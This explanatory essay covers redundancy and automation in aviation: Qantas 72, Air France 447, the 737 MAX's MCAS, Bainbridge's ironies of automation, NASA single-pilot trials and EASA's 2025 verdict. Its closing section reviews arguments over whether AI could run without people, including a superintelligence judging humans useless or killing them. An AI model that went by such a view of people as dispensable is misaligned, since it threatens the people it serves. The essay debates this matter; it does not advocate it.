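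Space-weather specialists doubt that the Sun was responsible. No burst of solar particles was under way in late October, according to *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre STCE. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, said solar radiation that day was far too low to affect the aircraft, Asianet Newsable reported. He suspects a cosmic ray, a high-energy particle from outside the solar system. Either kind of particle would have flipped a bit in the computer, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, and the software should have been able to tolerate that.

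Voting normally handles a flipped bit, as Daniels explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Programmers can add a second defence by storing three copies of critical data, as he and his colleagues did for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. He suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not check and that lacked enough protection of this kind. He says this is a guess, since Airbus has not published the details.

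### What voting missed

On the Qantas flight, two of the three air-data units gave correct data throughout. If unit 1 had stopped sending data or stuck at 50.6°, the computers would have rejected it within about a second and the aircraft would have flown on normally. The false data was accepted because it came in short bursts and carried a valid label, and because the software skipped the comparison at one moment. All three primary computers had this flaw, and a fourth air-data unit would not have fixed it.

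If Daniels is right about L104, the A320's computers also acted on data without checking it against another channel. Voting can fail even when the software always compares the readings, because ice can block several speed sensors at once and leave most of the readings false.

Redundancy still helped a great deal in both cases. The Qantas captain had accurate instruments to fly by because other sensors were working properly, and spare computers kept the elevators operating. Both aircraft landed safely. The Qantas sequence had occurred once in 28 million flight hours, but nobody has published a comparable rate for L104. Pilots could not have prevented either dive. Investigators and engineers worked out what had probably gone wrong, and technicians then changed the software on thousands of aircraft, which reduced the chance of another dive.

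## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: when pilots fail as the backup

The pilots of Qantas flight 72 had accurate instruments and plenty of height to recover. Three later crews did much worse. In 2009 two Air France pilots stalled an Airbus A330 after ice blocked its speed sensors. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software reacted to a false reading from one sensor. The three accidents killed 574 people. In each case the designers had counted on the pilots as the backup, so these accidents are the strongest evidence that an automated aircraft can need people who then do the job badly.

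### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Three pilots shared the long flight. At about 2 a.m. UTC the captain went to rest without formally saying which of the two co-pilots was in charge. The less experienced co-pilot was flying the plane.

An A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. According to the BEA's final report, ice crystals probably blocked all three within seconds of one another while the aircraft was at 35,000 feet. The computers detected that the speeds were inconsistent and correctly stopped using them. But without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without stall protection.

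| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aircraft rolls right. The co-pilot takes control, corrects the roll and pulls the nose up. The stall warning soon sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins at about 37,500 feet. The co-pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling up |
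| About 1 minute | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. All three displayed speeds agree again |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

To recover from the stall, the crew had to push the nose down and keep it there. They never did, and none of the three pilots mentioned a stall.

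The sensor fault was almost over by the time the stall began. The left-hand airspeed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for at most 61. The speed readings later became invalid again because of the stall.

BEA also simulated what the aircraft would have done in the first 50 seconds or so if the pilot had not touched the controls. It would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed very little. Somebody therefore needed to keep the wings level, but it was the pilot's inputs that caused the climb that led to the stall.

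### Why the crew did not recognise the stall

The Air France 447 pilots received no message that their speed readings were unreliable. The screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the messages changed quickly. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilot fear flying too fast. A separate alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

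Some of the automation also encouraged the wrong action. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times. At times the bars indicated a climb, and BEA thinks the pilot probably followed them. The stall warning had a worse flaw. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning. The correct response, pushing the nose down, made the reading valid and set the warning off again. At least twice the pilot then pulled up, and the warning stopped.

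Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise was set shortly after take-off, with the flight controls in their normal mode and no alarms. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

To see whether other crews would have done better, BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude changed by no more than about 1,000 feet. This is good evidence that most crews could cope, mainly by holding the aircraft steady until the readings returned. It doesn't show that failure was very rare, because 13 successes are compatible with a failure rate of about one in five, and BEA could only study flights with enough data.

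None of the 13 crews on the same flights appears to have used the procedure for unreliable speeds, and many crews in similar incidents thought the stall warning was false. Nobody had acted on this weakness. Airbus and Air France knew the probes could ice up and had begun replacing them. The first Air France aircraft received new probes the day before flight 447 took off. European regulators had reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory. Everyone believed the risk was under control, partly because a procedure existed.

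The BEA concluded that the safety model had failed in a "common failure mode". The model relied on pilots to steady the aircraft first and then find the right procedure. On flight 447, losing control of the flight path also made it impossible for the pilots to work out what was wrong. The two human defences were therefore not independent, and neither were the three probes, which all depended on the weather.

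### One sensor and an assumption about pilots

Ice defeated the redundancy on flight 447. On the 737 MAX, the redundancy was missing from the start.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counteract this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. Indonesian investigators listed this weakness among nine contributing factors in the first crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

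The pilots were the backup because there was no second sensor to reveal a false reading. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what Boeing assumed they would do: readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions.

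Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to respond in time. A higher rating would have brought stricter safety requirements, so Boeing's confidence in pilots made it easier to justify a design that left more for them to do.

Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, which moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but didn't simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement. On a real flight, the same reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and make the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The crews of the real flights therefore had several contradictory problems to solve instead of the single clear one in the simulator.

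### Three crews with the same problem

The first crew to face this problem landed safely. On the flight before the first crash, a Lion Air 737 MAX had a left-hand sensor reading about 20° too high, and the stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After several nose-down movements, the crew noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

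The captain reported some of the symptoms after landing, but the aircraft's log had no record of the stick shaker or the procedure that had solved the problem. According to the Indonesian findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, these omissions made it harder for the maintenance staff and the next crew to respond correctly. The sensor was also miscalibrated, and nobody had detected it.

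On 29 October 2018 the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610, with the same fault and a different crew. The first officer had to ask air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. MCAS began pushing the nose down once the crew retracted the flaps. They extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots fully countered all but the last few. All 189 people on board died. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reported that the pilots had never been told how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction.

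Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, describing the symptoms and instructing pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. A second accident still happened, which suggests that missing information was not the whole problem.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left-hand sensor jumped to 74.5°, 59.2° above the right-hand one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After a second push, the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, someone moved the stabiliser electrically, which would have been possible only with the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed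 the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

Investigators still disagree about how much the Ethiopian pilots contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian final report gave the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2023) objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved thought the pilots' performance played a greater role than the design.

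Both sides can be right about the facts. Three 737 MAX crews met this fault, and one landed. That is too few cases to give a success rate, but the result is hard to reconcile with a safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond correctly. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said neither of the crews that crashed had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

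### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months while Boeing changed it, according to Flightradar24. Dan Elwell, the FAA's deputy administrator, described the main software changes to a congressional hearing (Air101, 2019). MCAS would read both sensors and would not operate if they differed by 5.5° or more. It could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved.

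Two sensors can't show which of them is wrong, so MCAS has to switch off when they disagree. This is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without it. The sensors differed by about 20° on the two Lion Air flights and 59° on the Ethiopian one, so the new check would have kept MCAS from activating on any of them. The pilots would still have had a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings, but MCAS would not have pushed the nose down.

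### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) had described much of this problem decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants but included some examples from aviation. She argued that designers may automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people with whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are often the hardest.

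An operator who only watches an automated system is badly prepared to take over, for several reasons:

- Manual skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to move a control and when. Taking over usually means that something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.
- People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a system behaves by controlling it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
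- Good decisions depend on knowing what the system has just been doing. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. The captain of flight 447 came back to a falling aircraft and had no such time.

A computer may be given a job because it can weigh more information than a person can, and do so faster. A person monitoring it therefore cannot check its decisions in real time, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". An alarm can help, but someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

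Her argument is strongest for automation that works well nearly all the time. Operators get practice from handling faults, so a system that almost never fails gives them little practice and may need the most spending on training.

### What experiments have found

Bainbridge's claim about monitoring is based on work by Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. For two hours, he had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and respond when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four during the second. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for much longer than half an hour when very little happens.

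Being busy with other tasks can make airline pilots rely too much on automation. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993. They gave 24 volunteers a tracking task and a fuel-management task on a computer, while an automated system monitored for engine faults and sometimes missed one. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes, they caught about 82%. This difference disappeared in a second experiment in which monitoring was the only task.

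This result is a problem for designers because people supervised the automation best when they had reason to distrust it. Bainbridge had already warned against adding false failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. The volunteers lacked the training and responsibility of an airline crew, so the percentages should not be applied directly to a cockpit.

The evidence on lost skill is more mixed. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. These findings only partly fit flight 447, because the pilot's handling was also poor, though he was badly startled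 and flying at high altitude in an unfamiliar control mode.

A recent study outside aviation found a loss of skill within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI help. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths, and in 22.4% afterwards, when they worked without it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and looking for something rare on a screen is more like monitoring than hand-flying is.

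Automation can also improve human performance. Bainbridge cites simulator experiments in which people performed a single simple task better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit environment. In another experiment, computer advice made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The effect of automation depends on which work it removes and which work it leaves to the operator.

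### Automate further, or change the job?

One conclusion is that designers should stop using people as the backup and automate more. The MAX redesign supports this, because the software now compares two sensor readings to catch a fault before the stabiliser moves, where Boeing had expected pilots to respond amid several alarms. Flight 447 seems to support it too, since the aircraft would have stayed near its altitude if the pilot had left the pitch alone. The emergency procedure mainly told crews to set a fixed pitch and thrust, which a computer could do.

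More automation would not necessarily have been safer. In two of the 13 earlier incidents, crews re-engaged an autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. The BEA warned that the autopilot could then have moved the controls in ways unsuited to the aircraft's actual speed. On the MAX, MCAS was added automation, and it caused the dives. More automation works well when engineers understand a failure and can specify the response, but on the MAX they did so only after two crashes.

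The other conclusion is that people fail largely because designers give them a bad job, so designers should change the job. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the field too often treats variation in human performance as a danger to control, when it is an asset and few of the usual remedies would work without it. The first Lion Air crew is a good example. The captain switched the motor off, on and off again, and this showed him what the stabiliser was doing, although he didn't know about MCAS, the system causing it.

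The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and to require tools that show a crew which action is most urgent. It compared the MAX crews' confusion with that of the flight 447 crew. After the flight 447 accident, the BEA asked European regulators to study a dedicated warning for such faults, and it rated their response only "partially adequate".

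Redesigning the job also has limits. The FAA had issued new instructions before the Ethiopian flight, and the pilots apparently tried to follow them, but written instructions did not give them practice. Simulators can't fully reproduce surprise either, because pilots in training expect something to go wrong. Crews have saved aircraft in other emergencies, but nobody can predict from training records alone which crews will be able to do so.

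Bainbridge also sorted failures by how much time they leave for a response. She argued that a system should not be built if it can fail too fast for people to respond, the automatic response cannot be made reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When operators have more than a few seconds but less than the several minutes it takes to work out what is happening, they need a response they have practised so often that it takes little thought.

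By this standard MCAS needed an automatic check, because it could push the nose down again within five seconds of the last correction. The pilots of flight 447 had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, which was enough time to set a safe pitch and thrust from memory but not to read the messages and work out the fault. They had practised the response only once in the previous six months, and for a different part of the flight. Bainbridge suggested having operators briefly control the process by hand in every shift, or giving them regular simulator practice if that was impractical.

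## Removing one pilot: NASA's experiments and Europe's 2025 verdict

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. This doesn't always work, and on Air France 447 the second pilot did not stop the first from stalling the aircraft. Because parts of the industry want to fly large airliners with fewer pilots, NASA and a group of European research institutes have both tested what the second pilot contributes by having one pilot handle failures alone in a simulator.

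### Two proposals

*Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), a paper from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, traces how cockpit crews have shrunk over the decades. The de Havilland Comet of 1952 had two pilots, a flight engineer and a radio operator who also navigated. The Boeing 747-300 of 1983 had two pilots and an engineer, and the Airbus A350 of 2015 has only two pilots.

Two proposals go further. Under the first, both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. The second would have only one pilot for the whole flight. European rules currently require two pilots on duty in passenger jets and in any airliner with more than nine passenger seats.

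The rules already allow short periods with only one active pilot. Under a practice called controlled rest, the other pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to wake up fully. The first proposal would let one pilot fly alone for two hours or more.

According to ATI, the original motive for removing a pilot was to save money, and a possible pilot shortage is now a factor too. In *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, Johnson estimated for NASA that removing the first officer would cut the cost of the cockpit crew by about half, though new automation and ground staff would use up some of the savings. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting, and the first proposal would let two pilots do the same.

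### Six failures in a 737 simulator

NASA's largest test of these ideas used a Boeing 737-800 simulator belonging to the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Werfelman (2018), in *Cutting Back?*, summarises the results. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew from Denver to Albuquerque, and the researchers introduced six failures, including a fuel leak, false airspeed readings and a rudder control that ran away to one side. The pilots flew in three arrangements:

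- Two pilots worked together as usual.
- One pilot flew while the other "rested", wearing a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the cockpit.
- One pilot flew alone.

Everybody landed safely in all three arrangements, but the lone pilots came closer to trouble on the way.

One of the failures was a leak that drained a hydraulic system shortly before the descent and could disconnect the autopilot. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* that two-pilot crews took 0.9 minutes on average to start the right checklist. Crews in the other two arrangements took about three times as long. For the crews with a resting captain, most of the delay occurred because the experiment kept the captain out of action for two minutes after the alarm.

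Two of the six lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode, and the aircraft dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. The other spent almost ten minutes on checklists and troubleshooting with the autopilot off, while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet. Air traffic control had cleared him to descend, but he had not expected the descent to begin when it did.

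The resting pilot's return could also cause mistakes. One captain missed two checklist items because he assumed that his first officer had already worked through the list. One was switching off the hydraulic pumps, and an overheating pump could have started a fire.

The second failure was harder to understand. A broken drive shaft disabled one of the aircraft's generators, and the electrical system cut power to some equipment to reduce the load. This could shut down the units that keep the cabin pressurised. The table gives results from *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, with six runs in each column.

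| | Two pilots | One resting at first | One alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the critical checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Flying pilot's average safety rating (1 is best, 7 is worst) | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Landed safely | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With so few runs, the difference between four correct checklists and two could easily be chance. Even among full crews, a third never ran the critical checklist. None of the three lone pilots who lost cabin pressure put on an oxygen mask, but one of the two-pilot crews didn't either. Some pilots said that in a real aircraft they would have felt the pressure change in their ears.

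Lone pilots had a significantly higher workload in all six failures, according to Werfelman, and dropped some tasks to cope. They rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing went wrong. They found it acceptable for one pilot to rest during normal flights, but not during failures. Airline pilots have an interest in saying that airliners need two pilots, so the checklist times and the unnoticed descents are better evidence than the ratings.

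The safe landings don't show that one pilot is as safe as two. Assuming pilots flew each of the six failures alone six times, as they did these two, 36 safe landings would still be compatible with a crash rate of about one in twelve. The two failures in these papers also happened close to the destination, with the route already in the flight computer, and would have been harder to manage over an ocean.

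However, the experiment was also unfair to the lone pilots because they were flying an aircraft designed for two people and had no training in flying it alone. Kramer and colleagues concluded that any smaller crew would need significantly redesigned automation. The experiment could not show how well one pilot would do with that automation.

### A co-pilot on the ground

Another group at NASA tested whether someone on the ground could do part of the second pilot's job. These studies, which Johnson describes, had more encouraging results.

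The researchers first had pilots fly alone without help. The pilots made only minor errors, such as missing radio calls, and rated the workload as manageable. But nothing failed on these flights, and the pilots doubted they could have coped with a failure, bad weather or an unfamiliar airport.

The next study put the two pilots in separate rooms with an open microphone between them, and gave them problems that required diverting to another airport. The researchers found little difference in how well the pilots flew, but many more moments when one was confused about what the other was doing. In a third study, pilots had video of each other, shared charts, and a panel showing who was responsible for each task. They still preferred to sit together, but they managed every flight successfully and agreed that the idea seemed feasible.

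A ground operator for each flight would save little, because the airline would still pay two people. The savings depend on one operator looking after several flights and giving one of them full attention when something goes wrong. NASA therefore tested whether the operator's prior knowledge of a flight matters. *Pilot Situation Awareness and Its Implications for Single Pilot Operations* describes this study, with 35 commercial pilots. Johnson reports no meaningful difference between operators who had been monitoring the flight and those who joined when the trouble started.

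If this result holds up, it removes one objection to sharing operators. Several flights could still need help at once, for example when a storm closes a busy airport. An airline with enough operators to handle independent failures could then run short. The radio link would also have to be reliable and secure against attack.

*Enhanced ground support*, which draws on these NASA simulations, argues that crews could shrink without loss of safety if automation took over much of the monitoring and a ground pilot could step in as first officer. According to the paper, this hasn't happened yet because two pilots make up for each other's mistakes and either can take over if the other falls ill.

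### Counting accidents that did not happen

Investigators have found human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents. This figure leaves out the accidents people prevent, which is why Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, object when people conclude from it that flying would be safer with fewer humans. They compare the omission to one from the Second World War. The military wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit in the other places had not come back.

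Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that crews must deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights. The estimate comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), whose members came from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and a pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA). ALPA says the figure comes from audits in which observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights.

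ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) uses it to calculate that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes. The calculation appears to work like this:

1. From 2007 to 2016, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights worldwide for every accident.
2. If crews handled a malfunction on 20% of them, that makes about 126,000 flights with an intervention per accident.
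3. If human error contributed to 80% of accidents, dividing 126,000 by 0.8 gives about 157,000.

Pilots handle malfunctions on a fifth of flights, but most of these interventions do not prevent a crash. Many malfunctions are minor, and software could deal with some of the others.

The figure of 157,000 is more useful as a break-even point. If one in 157,000 of these malfunctions would have ended in an accident without the crew, pilots prevent as many accidents as human error contributes to. That fraction seems easy to exceed, and pilots also prevent trouble unrelated to malfunctions, such as flying into a storm. But nobody has measured the true fraction. The 80% may also include errors by people other than pilots, which removing pilots would not eliminate. And the comparison is between having pilots and having none, so it is very little help in judging the value of a second pilot.

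Better figures are hard to get because pilots rarely report their successes. The pilots NASA interviewed saw adapting to small disturbances as an ordinary part of the job. Automatic flight records can fill some of the gap. Holbrook and colleagues used them to find flights on which a pilot reset the speed or slowed the descent early enough to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet.

But such records can be difficult to interpret. In an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 American airports, only 12.4% of flights fully followed the published path. Pilots who deviated may have had good reasons, such as avoiding bad weather, but the flight data alone cannot show whether they did.

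### Europe's test of one pilot in cruise

After manufacturers approached EASA, the European regulator, it commissioned a study of the first proposal to test whether flying with one pilot in cruise could be at least as safe as flying with two. Dutch and German aerospace research centres did much of the work, and *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), published in June 2025, presents the conclusions.

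The researchers examined about two dozen situations a crew may face, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They used published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, one in an Airbus A320 and one in an A350. The solo periods they considered lasted up to two and a half hours. They found several problems they could not solve.

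The first was incapacitation. If a pilot falls ill or becomes confused, a colleague in the next seat usually notices. In a 1971 study in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated, their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. The researchers found no device that could do as well. Eye-tracking cameras may not work well with sunglasses or in poor light. Software could check for illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch anything for long periods. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and many cargo flights have no flight attendants.

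Fatigue was another problem in the A320 simulator, where 80% of the crews reported high levels of it during the solo period and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. This fits the older research on how quickly people lose vigilance when little is happening.

The sleeping pilot may not be much help in an emergency either. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the proposed procedure had the pilot wait before taking part in decisions. Most participants found the wait hard to stick to, and some thought it unrealistic, especially for a captain. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand the situation and put on a mask.

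Grogginess had no measurable effect on performance in the A320 simulator. Crews also handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest period short. But few people took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews did report difficulty starting to work as a team again.

A lone pilot also has nobody to check decisions. In the A350 simulator, one pilot dealing with a passenger's medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. When the other pilot came back, the two corrected the mistake together. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that could check every decision.

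The last problem was toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average, so many would need to leave the controls during a two-and-a-half-hour solo period.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA says in its summary that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" compared with current cockpits.

This finding does not show that flying with one pilot in cruise would be unsafe, let alone that it could never be safe. The manufacturers had told the researchers that new aircraft would have systems to detect incapacitation and support a lone pilot, but did not provide details, so the researchers could not judge whether these would work. A regulator can still reasonably say no at this stage, because those who want to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement is as good.

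### Aircraft that can land themselves

In a companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) considered flights with one pilot throughout. They concluded that such an airliner would have to be able to fly and land itself, since its only pilot might collapse. The pilot would then be useful mainly for making decisions when something unforeseen happened.

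Some aircraft can already do part of this. Rutten and colleagues describe systems that automatically start a descent if the cabin loses pressure, and others that land the aircraft when they detect that the pilot can't fly or when a passenger presses a button.

In FAA figures from the 1980s, charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. The figures come from accident data, which may leave out cases in which a lone pilot recovered in time. Even so, they are strong evidence for having some kind of backup, and an automatic landing system might have saved many of the people who died.

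The system wouldn't have to be perfect to help, because it is needed only on the rare flights when the pilot is incapacitated. The harder problem is detecting when it should take over. A delay of a minute or so may do no harm in cruise, but just after take-off or before landing the system would have to react almost instantly, so waiting for someone in the cabin to press a button would take too long.

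Automatic landing also replaces only part of what the second pilot does. It would not have alerted the pilot in the A350 simulator that he had picked the wrong airport, or the lone 737 pilots that they were losing height. Regulators accept more risk in small aircraft, partly because fewer people are on board, so a system approved for a small aircraft may not be good enough for an airliner.

### Manufacturers, unions and the regulator

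Airbus has been developing technology for smaller crews. According to Rutten and colleagues, its aims include detecting a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, simplifying the cockpit, helping the pilot manage failures and allowing a safe toilet break on long flights. These aims closely match the problems in the European study, but Airbus has an interest in selling aircraft that are cheaper to operate. In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, Matessa, Strybel and colleagues expect smaller crews to save money without making flying less safe if airlines introduce them properly. Matessa worked for Rockwell Collins, which makes cockpit electronics.

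The savings are uncertain, at least for the first proposal. The European researchers expected no economic benefit from longer working hours, because they found no sign that regulators planned to relax the limits on pilots' duty time. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training.

ALPA opposes both proposals. The union is protecting its members' jobs as well as passengers. Its *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* argues that pilots can see, feel, smell or hear signs of trouble before sensors detect them, and accuses supporters of smaller crews of wanting to cut costs. It also claims that research by NASA and the FAA shows the risks of single-pilot flying "far outweigh" the benefits. NASA's results support keeping two pilots in today's cockpits, but every lone pilot in the 737 experiment landed safely, and the studies with ground operators were fairly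 encouraging.

Opinion may be moving towards the union's side. Dubois reports in *New Research and Technologies Fuel Single-Pilot Operations Debate* that support is growing for keeping at least two people in the cockpit, although a smaller crew had long seemed inevitable.

EASA has not ruled out smaller crews in the long term. It plans to focus first on introducing the new technology in cockpits that still have two pilots, and says any later change will depend on data from those flights. This order is sensible because the second pilot will be there to notice if a system for detecting incapacitation misses a case or raises a false alarm. Regulators can then learn how often these errors happen before anyone has to rely on the system.

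## Claims that AI could run without people

Aviation regulators are still asking whether an airliner can fly with one pilot instead of two. Some writers on AI risk consider a much larger step, in which machines keep themselves running without people. This matters to them partly because an AI that needs people to maintain it would destroy itself by killing them.

### The dependence argument

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, argued in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, May 2023) that AI depends on people to maintain its infrastructure. Large staffs constantly fix the electricity, phone and online services that seem automatic to customers. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, Lee wrote, the internet would quickly stop, and so would any AI connected to it. Few if any robots could repair a power line or replace a failed server,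 and robots also need people to repair them.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, makes a similar argument. Before AI could do without people, they write, mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data-centre construction, cable-laying and the logistics that connect them would all have to run by themselves. "For now, AI depends on us." They expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost any mental task, to recognise this and protect humanity, as people have reason to protect the plants that make their oxygen. They also think fully automating the economy would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene.

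Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) goes further and puts the risk at "precisely zero" unless AI has a body that can maintain and copy itself, because people could always pull the plug. This is too strong, because a machine could kill people without outliving them. Richards and colleagues themselves warn of drastic consequences if a flawed AI controlled nuclear weapons. An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive only if it aims to keep existing and understands that it depends on them.

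An AI could also need people without obeying them. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the major decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the manual work it assigns, though he doubts they would tolerate this.

### How long is "for now"?

Lee and Richards and colleagues all accept that AI's dependence on people could end. The usual reply is that it will end sooner than they think, and that needing people today is no reason for an AI, or the company that owns it, to stay dependent on them. Uber, for example, depended on its drivers while trying to develop cars that would replace them.

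*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people would only slow a superintelligence down, even in building a power station. It cites chess, where a person and a computer together now do worse than the computer alone. Chess suits this argument because the rules never change and both players can see the whole board, whereas a power station can fail in ways nobody has written down. Still, the example shows that human help can go from essential to harmful within one field.

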